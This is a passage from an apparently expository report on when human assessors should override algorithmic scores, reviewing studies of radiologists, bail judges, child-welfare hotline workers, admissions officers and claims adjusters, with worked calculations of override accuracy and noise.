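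A simplified calculation, separate from the models in the paper, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let local conditions move the cost of a roof by a typical $3,000 either way from the software's price. The adjuster makes random slips when she handles facts that the software also has, such as the area of the roof, and separate random slips when she judges local conditions. The software discounts her answer in the best proportion, given how unreliable it is. The typical remaining error is then the square root of

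V × S / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the local effect (3,000²) and S is the variance of the slips in her answer. A direct forecast contains both kinds of slip, and an adjustment contains only those about local conditions.

| Typical slip on shared facts | Typical slip on local conditions | Error left after a direct forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $950 | $950 |
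| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,790 | $950 |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $2,430 | $950 |
| $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,310 | $2,120 |

Without any input from the adjuster, the typical error would be $3,000 in every row. Asking her for an adjustment gains nothing when she is perfectly consistent about the shared facts, and gains more the less consistent she is. The gain nearly disappears in the last row, where her knowledge of local conditions is unreliable. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the gain follows this pattern in their models, and their experiments with students and online workers supported it.

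Two papers point to the same practice, although they are not fully independent because Tong is an author of both. Both deal with quantities that have a right answer, such as the number of units sold. Home-care hours have no right answer, but the nurse can still use the method. The nurse could write, "Her carer leaves in six weeks, which removes the 5-point deduction," and the points table would convert that adjustment into 11 hours. Writing "I would have given her 11" would instead be a rival forecast, which includes whatever the nurse thinks about baths and stairs. A review form could easily ask for the adjustment only.

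The method helps less when what the assessor has is a trained impression. The nurse who senses that Mrs Adler is confused may be able to say that the award should be higher, but she has no good way to say by how much, and her answer will be closer to the last row of the table.

### Radiologists with the patient's history

Students and online workers may handle information worse than professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system on a screen much like the one they normally use.

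The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. A radiologist normally also has the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which can change the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. Privacy rules and practical obstacles make it hard to collect such histories for training an AI, so the radiologists had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

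Every radiologist saw the X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's history, the AI's predictions, both, or neither. In one version of the experiment, participants diagnosed 15 different patients under each of these four conditions. In another, they diagnosed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further group diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how each radiologist's judgment of the same patient changed.

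The researchers measured accuracy against the average of the probabilities that five chest specialists at Mount Sinai gave when diagnosing each patient. This is a sensible standard, but it doesn't establish whether the patient was ill. The specialists had read the patients' histories, so a radiologist who also had the history was working from the same material as the people who set the standard.

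Patients' histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their stated probabilities towards its predictions. With the predictions, diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident but got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved among radiologists who were unsure themselves but got worse among those who were confident.

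More information should never make a careful reasoner worse off, because she can always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They used a formula that works with odds, where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds on her own information)

A radiologist who weighs the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. If b is larger than d, she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own information, which is *automation bias*. If b is smaller, she gives it too little, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. A separate mistake, *signal dependence neglect*, is treating the AI's opinion as independent of her own when both come from the same X-ray.

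Suppose a radiologist has seen a shadow on the image and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would triple the odds. If she treats it as independent of the shadow, she gets 9 to 1, or 90%. But the prediction is based largely on the same shadow. If it adds only a fifth to the odds once the shadow has been counted, the correct answer is 3.6 to 1, or 78%. If she also gives the AI half the weight she should, with b at 0.5 and d at 1, she gets about 5.2 to 1, or 84%. In this example, her two mistakes partly cancel out, but she is still too sure.

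The radiologists' behaviour fitted a combination of automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. According to the researchers' theory, automation neglect alone would have made the AI less helpful, but still helpful. Signal dependence neglect can make advice harmful because it leads to double counting. Distrust doesn't seem to explain much of the result, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

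A nurse in a claims scheme could make the same mistake. The software got its 7 points by adding up answers she recorded herself. If she thinks Mrs Adler is managing fairly well and then sees a middling score, she may take it as independent confirmation of her view.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital could best divide the work, given the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was best to leave the diagnosis either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the prediction correctly with their own information, it would be best to show it to them for many more patients. But the calculation sorts cases by the AI's prediction, so the same method would miss a case like Mrs Adler's.

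### Showing how uncertain the system is

Displaying a system's uncertainty may not make assessors use it more wisely. In the radiology experiment, uncertain predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse, even though the AI gave its advice as probabilities and they could see whether the predicted chance of a disease was 95% or 50%. Before they began, participants had also studied 50 example patients with the AI's output, learned that it used only the X-ray, and correctly answered questions about the instructions.

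This fits the remedy McLaughlin and Spiess derived from theory, which is to withhold a recommendation when the system is unsure. Every radiologist who saw the AI's advice saw it as probabilities, so this doesn't prove that displaying uncertainty is useless. A direct test would give some of them a plain yes or no instead and compare the results.

### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

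The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested whether it mattered which of two defensible scores admissions officers happened to see. It covered 19,545 applications during a real admissions cycle at a highly selective American university in 2021–22. The officers never saw how uncertain a score was, so the experiment did not test the effect of displaying uncertainty, though the paper's title can suggest that it did.

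The researchers could not ethically make up bad scores for real applicants, so they built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information. One was trained on one earlier year of data and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, with an average gap of 1.5 tenths across all applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, which model's score from 1 to 10 the officer would see.

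Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the average effect of the more favourable score on the decision about the same person. If officers would admit 40% of applicants when shown the higher scores and 30% when shown the lower ones, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

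The result rules out effects of much more than one percentage point. However, officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment shows that the displayed score did not dominate decisions, but it cannot exclude an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

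Lee and colleagues also checked whether larger gaps between the scores had larger effects, and found no steady pattern. Some signs in that breakdown appear to be reversed. Where the model trained on one year gave a score three tenths higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants shown the higher score and 1.6% of those shown the lower. The table prints this positive effect as negative. Correcting the signs still leaves no steady pattern, because at a gap of five tenths the higher score went with fewer admissions, whichever model gave it.

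Officers might have paid little attention to the scores, or they might have used them but disregarded small differences. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this is weak evidence that the scores influenced officers. The models were built to predict whom the university would admit, so these applicants would have been admitted more often even if no officer had looked at the scores.

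The setting also gave officers unusual freedom. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and no one was automatically admitted or rejected because of it. Officers could also read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had never seen the letters. In Mrs Adler's case, by contrast, the automated result becomes the award unless the nurse or someone else acts. An assessor who has to act to change a default may behave quite differently from an officer who forms her own view and consults a score.

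Other trials that Lee and colleagues review suggest that professionals often rely on their own judgement. Imai and colleagues found in a randomised trial that giving judges a risk assessment of defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. Schechtman and colleagues, who studied student advisers at Georgia State University, estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

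People can be independent of the system in this way and still judge badly when to override it. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. An assessor who overrides wrong results less often than right ones can meet the break-even condition only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

### Finding out whether a judgement adds anything

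The admissions experiment does not test who was right. An agency that wants to know whether its assessors' departures from the automated assessment contain real information could start from an idea in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024). The paper uses human judgement to distinguish between people who are *algorithmically indistinguishable*, meaning that they look the same to a predictive algorithm.

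Suppose 100 claimants give identical answers on the home-care form, so the software has to give them all the same result. Before the result appears, nurses mark 20 of them as likely to need more help soon. Six months later, 12 of those 20 have needed more help, compared with 8 of the other 80. The nurses must have picked up something the form did not record, because the two groups gave the same answers. If the figures had been 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, the rate would have been 20% in both groups, and the nurses' marks would have added nothing.

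The comparison avoids a common unfairness to assessors. A nurse may be less accurate than the software across all claimants because she adds up points badly, yet still be very good at distinguishing between people the software treats alike. The adjuster who went halfway on every roof was in much the same position. But the agency would need a later outcome to compare with the nurses' marks. Requests for more help are an imperfect one because some people in need never ask.

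### From an experiment to a claims office

The main strength of these studies is random assignment. Agarwal and colleagues can conclude that patient histories improved diagnoses because they randomly assigned access to the histories. In ordinary hospital records, cases where the radiologist saw the history could have worse results even if histories always help, because radiologists may look up the history only when a case is already difficult.

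But the researchers gave participants the private information, and in the radiology experiment it appeared on the screen next to the image. Assessors have to find such information themselves. Mrs Adler's nurse heard a remark at the door as she was leaving, and she had to notice that it mattered, decide whether to believe it and remember it when she saw the result. The experiments measure how well people use local knowledge once they have it, but provide much less evidence about how often they find it.

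Time pressure also differs. The radiologists had no explicit time limits, though most worked for companies that received a fee per case. A nurse with four more visits that day may accept 6 hours because an override takes twenty minutes to write up. Or she may override carelessly, as Campbell's busy loan officers seem to have done when they relied on soft information. A heavy workload could therefore lead to too few overrides or to worse ones, and an agency would have to measure which.

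The radiologists were diagnosing past patients, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and none had to justify disagreeing with the AI to a manager or an auditor. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts that having to justify disagreement would make people keep quiet about what they know. The admissions officers made real decisions under a real workload, but their university had told them from the start that the score was only a guide.

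## What happened where assessors were free to override

Judges, hotline workers and inspectors override algorithms in decisions with real consequences, using information they found themselves. Studies of their work therefore resemble claims assessment more closely than experiments with old X-rays do. But researchers who study working systems rarely control who decides what, and they usually see only the result of the decision a person made.

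### The missing outcome

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. If a judge detains someone whose estimated risk was low enough for release, nobody finds out whether the judge was right, because a detained defendant has no opportunity to miss court or be arrested again.

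Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also have released 80, and 70 people are on both lists. Of those 70, 7 miss court or are arrested again, which researchers call *misconduct*. Of the 10 people only the judge would release, 2 commit misconduct. Her misconduct rate is therefore 9 out of 80, or about 11%. The algorithm's rate can't be calculated from the 70 people on both lists, 10% of whom committed misconduct, because it would also have released 10 people who are now in jail. If 5 of them would have committed misconduct, its rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%, and the judge did better. If none would have, its rate is 7 out of 80, or about 9%, and the algorithm did better.

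Comparing judges with the algorithm using only released defendants is most unfair to good judges. A good judge detains risky defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so only the safer ones are counted and the algorithm looks better than it is. Angelova and colleagues tried making the best and worst assumptions about all the detained defendants in real cases, but could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

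### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues worked around the problem in their study of bail judges. The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. The judges saw the score and the recommendation but were free to override it. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

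The method has four steps.

1. *Hold the release rate constant.* A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends may still rank them by risk in the same way. The researchers therefore compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does, starting with the lowest scores.
2. *Use the rota.* The court assigns judges to shifts, and a defendant gets whoever is on duty. Among cases from the same kind of shift, chance largely determines which judge hears which case, so every judge should see defendants who are about equally risky on average.
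3. *Estimate the missing outcomes.* Take all the defendants who score below some cut-off. If one judge released every one of them, their misconduct rate would be the true rate for the group. If no judge is that lenient, the researchers plot a point for each judge, with the share of the group she released on one axis and the misconduct rate among those she released on the other. They draw a straight line through the points and read off the rate at 100% release.
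4. *Repeat this for other cut-offs.* The results form a curve of the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate. A judge whose own rate lies above the curve did worse than the algorithm.

The third step assumes that the line continues straight into a region with few or no judges. This is a modest assumption here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

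In the main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split when they published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Different ways of drawing the line and joining the cut-offs put the share who did worse between 87% and 98%. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

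The algorithm did only slightly better than chance. If the court had released just over 80% of defendants by score, about 13.8% of those released would have committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% if it had picked the same number at random. Yet an estimated 69% of the judges did worse than random selection. This result is much less certain than the comparison of judges with the algorithm, since the alternative estimates run from 41% to 92%. The judges may have done worse than chance because they often set money bail and can misjudge who is able to pay it. When the researchers counted only defendants released without money bail, nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm, but only 8% did worse than chance.

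### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode it about equally often. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the second group, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only 62 judges.

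Both groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. For example, both were about 14 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score. The researchers then built a model of how each group usually decided from the recorded facts, as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The two models' decisions would have led to almost the same misconduct rate. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs.

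The likely explanation is that the better judges made good use of private information, such as evidence from a defence lawyer that the defendant has strong ties to the community. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on this suggestive. They had sorted the judges by results, so the better group was bound to have some lead, and the part of that lead that recorded facts cannot explain could come from private information or luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

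The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant news. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The case provided almost no information about the next defendants, and a different judge had usually made the original release decision. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. A claims assessor could react in the same way to a colleague's story about a fraudulent roof claim.

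### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the estimated chance that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the foster-care score is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can drop it with a supervisor's approval.

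The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. It would be unethical to mislead hotline workers about children on purpose, but the fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, study how workers respond to a wrong score. They calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown and the worker's decision.

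Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Outside the top band, there was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high.

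The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records, which showed the family history that the software had lost. They also think it helped that the workers had learned the job without a score. Nobody knows whether workers who start after the tool arrives will do as well.

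The workers may not have noticed a fault. Anyone who reads the records and forms her own view will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even if she thinks the software is working perfectly. This gives an agency some protection from faults that nobody suspects, but it should still correct the input once it finds a fault.

### How both findings can hold

The hotline workers could see facts that the software should have used but had lost. The bail judges' algorithm was working as designed, so to improve on it they had to learn a fact it did not use and give that fact the right weight. This is much harder than noticing lost data, because a person who would immediately spot a missing criminal record may not know how much a defendant's steady job should count.

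The studies also measure different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers departed more often from wrong scores than from right ones, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether the departures made results better or worse overall. As the break-even condition implies, people can be better than chance at spotting errors and still make results worse overall.

In the Allegheny study, workers dropped 43% of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label and slightly under 34% of those with a correct one. If the correct label always gave the right decision, overriding at those rates would do net harm unless roughly four in ten labels were wrong. This calculation overstates the harm, because a high score does not always mean that an investigation is worthwhile. Even so, the study's main finding doesn't show whether overrides helped on balance.

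### Aims that the score leaves out

A score may correctly predict something other than what the decision depends on. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) illustrates this with a randomised trial in another American child-protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look up a score estimating the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. They did not have to look, and they could depart from the score without anyone's permission.

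The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than the others, although the teams investigated no more families. The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since the chance of an investigation barely changed from low scores to high ones, with or without the tool. This was sensible, because the workers had to decide where a visit would help, and the score measured only risk. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might achieve little for them, however great the danger.

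The meeting notes suggest how the score may have been useful anyway. Teams were slightly more likely to mention siblings, custody, and what had changed since earlier reports when they had the tool. The benefit was mostly in complicated cases, including those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Perhaps the score summarised a long family history, which left the team more time to discuss the latest call.

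The trial is good evidence for giving workers a score and leaving the decision to them. It is weaker evidence that workers with the score do better than the score alone, because legal and practical obstacles kept the trial from including a group of families for whom the score decided. Grimon and Mills had to estimate the results for such a group, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. One of their main signs that workers chose better cases to investigate was lower later harm among the children they did not investigate, but this result was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

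Fairness may be another aim that the score leaves out. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that relying on the Allegheny score alone would have led the county to investigate Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis after the county supplied corrected data.

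| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Part of this difference arises because the workers investigated fewer children overall than they would have by following the score alone. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant. But the relative gap shrank too. On the corrected data, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the score alone, compared with 16% under the workers' decisions. Overrides do not always narrow such gaps, and judges in Kentucky used them unequally by race.

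The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the score alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected data the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also object to the measure, because accuracy here means predicting the outcome the score was designed to predict, which the workers were not trying to do.

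That objection can be right, but anyone who overrides a system could make it, so an organisation should check whether its staff really served another aim. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, checked this in a city department that inspects restaurants. The department gave inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, some chosen by the inspectors' own rankings, some by each restaurant's average number of past violations, and some by a more complex model that also used Yelp reviews. Restaurants chosen by either algorithm had over 50% more violations than those chosen by the inspectors.

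The inspectors were only half as likely to visit the restaurants that an algorithm recommended as those they had ranked highly themselves. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that they did this to save travel time, catch up on overdue inspections, or look for more serious violations or more popular restaurants. Most of the inspectors had probably had time to get to know the local kitchens, because the department moved them to a different neighbourhood only every two years.

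Hiring managers who overrule job tests may also have aims of their own. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who overrode the recommendations more often ended up with worse hires overall, according to Angelova and colleagues. Here too, outcomes are missing, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Abaluck and colleagues (2020) reported that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. But the doctors may have had local knowledge that nobody measured. Angelova and colleagues point out that neither study can show how much discretion changed the accuracy of decisions.

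*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, 2015) found that a car lender gained when local staff adjusted prices from a central list. Its customers did not necessarily gain, because a salesperson's local knowledge can include knowing which borrowers will accept a higher interest rate. An adjuster could similarly tell which claimants would settle for less than their roofs cost to repair, and an insurer that judged overrides by profit would count this as skill.

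### Overrides that change the outcome

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people on parole in Georgia, where an algorithm gives each person a risk score from 1 to 10. The score sets the default level of supervision, which is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 or 10. Parole officers can choose a different level. In 8,352 cases near the cut-offs, they chose a stricter level 1,254 times and a more lenient one 941 times.

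Within three years, the police had arrested 55% of the people with stricter overrides, 63% of those with lenient overrides and 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. These figures could reflect differences between the people in each group rather than the effect of the overrides. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on the assignment of officers to parolees, which they treat as random, and compared people near the same cut-off. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect.

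They suggest that the officers noticed something the algorithm had missed, but if closer supervision prevents crime for almost anyone, an officer who picked people at random could get the same improvement. To find out whether the officers chose well, researchers would have to give the same amount of extra supervision to other people with similar scores and see whether reoffending fell by less. The lenient overrides are also encouraging, since they may have saved officers' time without increasing crime, but the lack of a significant effect on crime doesn't prove there was none.

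In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), a study of reoffending scores in the American federal system, Cohen and colleagues found that officers' overrides did not improve the predictions. This is compatible with the Georgia result. Officers may be no better than the score at predicting who will reoffend, but watching some people more closely may still make those people behave better.

A claims agency could easily make the same mistake. It might find that people whose nurses raised their home care hours had fewer falls than similar people whose hours stayed the same. But more help probably prevents falls for anyone who receives it, so the agency would learn that home care works and little about whether its nurses had picked the people who needed it most.

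### Testing whether a judgement adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for the narrower question of whether a person's judgements contain any useful information that the system's inputs do not. The test works like the comparison of 100 claimants with identical answers, but it can also be used when the answers are only nearly the same.

Suppose two claimants give the same answers on the home-care form. Before any result appears, a nurse marks one of them as likely to need more help soon and leaves the other unmarked. If she knows nothing relevant beyond the form, she is as likely to mark the wrong person as the right one. The test takes many such pairs and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to swap the two judgements. It then measures how well the shuffled judgements would have predicted what happened, and repeats this process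 many times. If the real judgements predicted better than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck is a poor explanation for their accuracy.

Suppose there are 10 pairs in which the nurse marked one claimant and only one of the two later needed more help. If she marked the right person in 9 pairs, shuffling the marks would do at least as well only about 1% of the time. If she was right in 6, shuffling would do at least as well about 38% of the time, so the agency would have no good evidence that she knew anything extra.

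Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decide whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score lacked. Both findings can be true, just as a nurse who adds up points badly may still be good at telling apart claimants with identical answers.

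Passing the test therefore shows that someone could gain from combining the doctors' judgement with the score, not that the doctors should have the last word. If assessors repeatedly fail the test on plenty of data, the organisation has a reason to restrict their overrides. Assessors can also pass wrongly when the pairs are not closely matched. If one claimant's recorded answers were slightly worse than the other's, the nurse may have relied on that difference, which was also available to the software.

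The test is harder to interpret when the person acts on her judgement. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to student advisers at Georgia State University, who used algorithmic warnings alongside regular meetings. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did in each, such as sending a student to see an instructor or changing a course schedule. Five kinds of intervention passed the test. In their comments, advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and other personal circumstances that the university's records might not include.

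Schechtman and colleagues use this to estimate that two-thirds of interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The targeting is only plausible because, if students who see an instructor get better grades, the adviser may have chosen students who would benefit or students who were about to improve anyway, or the visit may help everyone equally. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of what advisers did cannot establish expert targeting by themselves. The advising programme did improve grades and graduation at Georgia State in a randomised trial, but the trial tested the programme as a whole, and Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating institutions with significant benefits.

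### From courts to claims

The findings from bail courts apply best to claims where an assessor has to predict something. A nurse who thinks that Mrs Adler is more confused than she seems, and will soon need more help, is making a prediction much like that of a judge who thinks a defendant will turn up for trial. Most of the judges predicted badly, although they did it every working day. An agency should be reluctant to assume, without evidence, that its nurses do better.

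These findings apply less well to the daughter's departure. The nurse has learned that an answer on the form will be out of date in six weeks, and the scheme's points table shows how that will change the score. Her position is closer to that of the hotline workers, who could see family history that the score had left out and who did fairly well. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosing what is already the case and forecasting what people will do. A claims assessor may do both in one visit, so an agency could have good reason to trust her assessment of the damaged bathroom but much less reason to trust her forecast for next winter.

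Differences between individuals probably matter in claims too. If 10% of assessors improve on the software and 90% make it worse, the average is a poor guide to what any one assessor should be allowed to do. Neither experience nor override rate identified the good judges in the bail study, so it offers little help in finding good assessors in advance. The study covered about 600 cases per judge, and a nurse who makes four visits a day would need most of a working year to reach that number.

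Even then, an agency would need an outcome to measure. The bail judges had one lawful aim, to release as many people as possible while keeping misconduct low, and court records showed how well they met it. Home care has no equivalent. An agency could count falls, but that wouldn't show whether Mrs Adler was clean, fed and reasonably content.

An insurer can evaluate overrides of roof repair estimates more easily. As long as the owner has the roof repaired and the estimate doesn't influence the builder's price, the insurer can compare both the software's $10,000 estimate and the adjuster's $16,000 estimate with the invoice. It can then count how often each adjuster's changes brought the estimate closer to the actual cost, without relying on a lenient judge or assuming a straight-line relationship.

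## How much inconsistency overrides bring back

An insurer can measure how consistent its adjusters are by giving several of them the same claim and comparing their answers. It doesn't need builders' invoices for this, though checking estimates against invoices would show how accurate the adjusters are. These comparisons help show how much consistency an organisation loses when it allows overrides.

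### How a noise audit works

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe helping two financial firms run a *noise audit*, which measures how far professionals disagree about the same case. Managers wrote a few realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of them, as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that word could not spread. Nobody told the participants that the study was about reliability, so they had no reason to coordinate their answers.

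For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by their average. If one employee says $600 and the other $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800, and the result is 50%. The *noise index* for a case is the average result over all pairs.

The method doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two adjusters price the same roof at $8,000 and $12,400, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the roof costs. But an audit cannot detect an error that everyone shares, because adjusters who all forget to include scaffolding may still agree perfectly.

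Executives at the two firms expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average noise index was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, and no case scored below 34%. Among employees with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%, so experience didn't help much, if at all. These figures come from only ten cases at two unnamed firms, but the gap between the expected and measured inconsistency is too wide for an unusual choice of cases to explain.

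Kahneman and a colleague also audited an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, underwriters pricing identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters setting payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43%. The two prices for the roof, $8,000 and $12,400, differ by 43%. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman instead gave a figure of about 58% for people who assess the size of claims. Both claims figures are several times 10%, the median guess of 828 executives from various industries.

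One person's judgments can also vary from day to day. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. If an agency sent every proposed override to one supervisor, it would remove the differences between supervisors, but that supervisor could still decide the same case differently on different days.

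### Disability examiners with similar claims

Participants in a noise audit know that no customer will receive the amount they write down. Records of real decisions don't have this weakness, but two people rarely decide the same claim, so researchers have to compare groups of similar claims.

In the United States, examiners in state offices make the first decision on applications for federal disability benefits. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched applications to examiners and compared the share of applicants each examiner approved. These shares differed even among examiners with similar cases. Maestas and colleagues estimated that for 23% of applicants, the decision depended on which examiner they were assigned. French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, used similar differences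 between the judges who hear appeals. All these officials apply the same federal rules, but the rules leave them to judge how far an illness limits a person's work.

Comparing allowance rates can miss some of the disagreement between examiners. Two examiners who each approve 35% of claims may be approving different people. A noise audit would detect this because it compares their decisions case by case.

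### How often two assessors would treat a claim differently

The insurance audit measured inconsistency among people who set amounts themselves. Assessors who can override software start from its result and usually leave it alone, so they should bring back only part of that inconsistency. How much they bring back depends on how often they override and whether they choose the same claims to override.

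Suppose one assessor overrides 2% of automated results and another overrides 12%, independently of each other. They treat a claim differently if exactly one of them would override the result. The chance that only the first would is 0.02 × 0.88, or 1.76%, and the chance that only the second would is 0.12 × 0.98, or 11.76%. So for about 13.5% of claims, the treatment depends on which assessor handles them.

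A manager might try to fix this by telling both assessors to override 7% of results, which is their average. If they still choose independently, they will treat 13% of claims differently (2 × 0.07 × 0.93), so equalising their rates barely reduces the inconsistency. They would never differ if they overrode the same 7% of claims and replaced each result with the same amount. Assessors therefore need to agree on what counts as a reason to override, and an override rate doesn't show whether they do.

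A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how much inconsistency returns. Suppose two adjusters would differ by 40% on average if they priced every roof from scratch. If each independently overrides 10% of the software's prices, at least one of them departs from the software on 19% of claims. If their prices differ by 40% on average on those claims and match on the rest, the average difference across all claims is 7.6%, about a fifth of what it would be without the software. At the 18% override rate of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, the share would be about a third. The true share could be higher, since adjusters are likely to override the claims that are hardest to price, which are also the ones they disagree about most.

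### Adding bias and noise together

The insurer may accept some noise if the software has errors of its own. Statisticians compare the two with the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared differences between each payment and the right one. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + spread²

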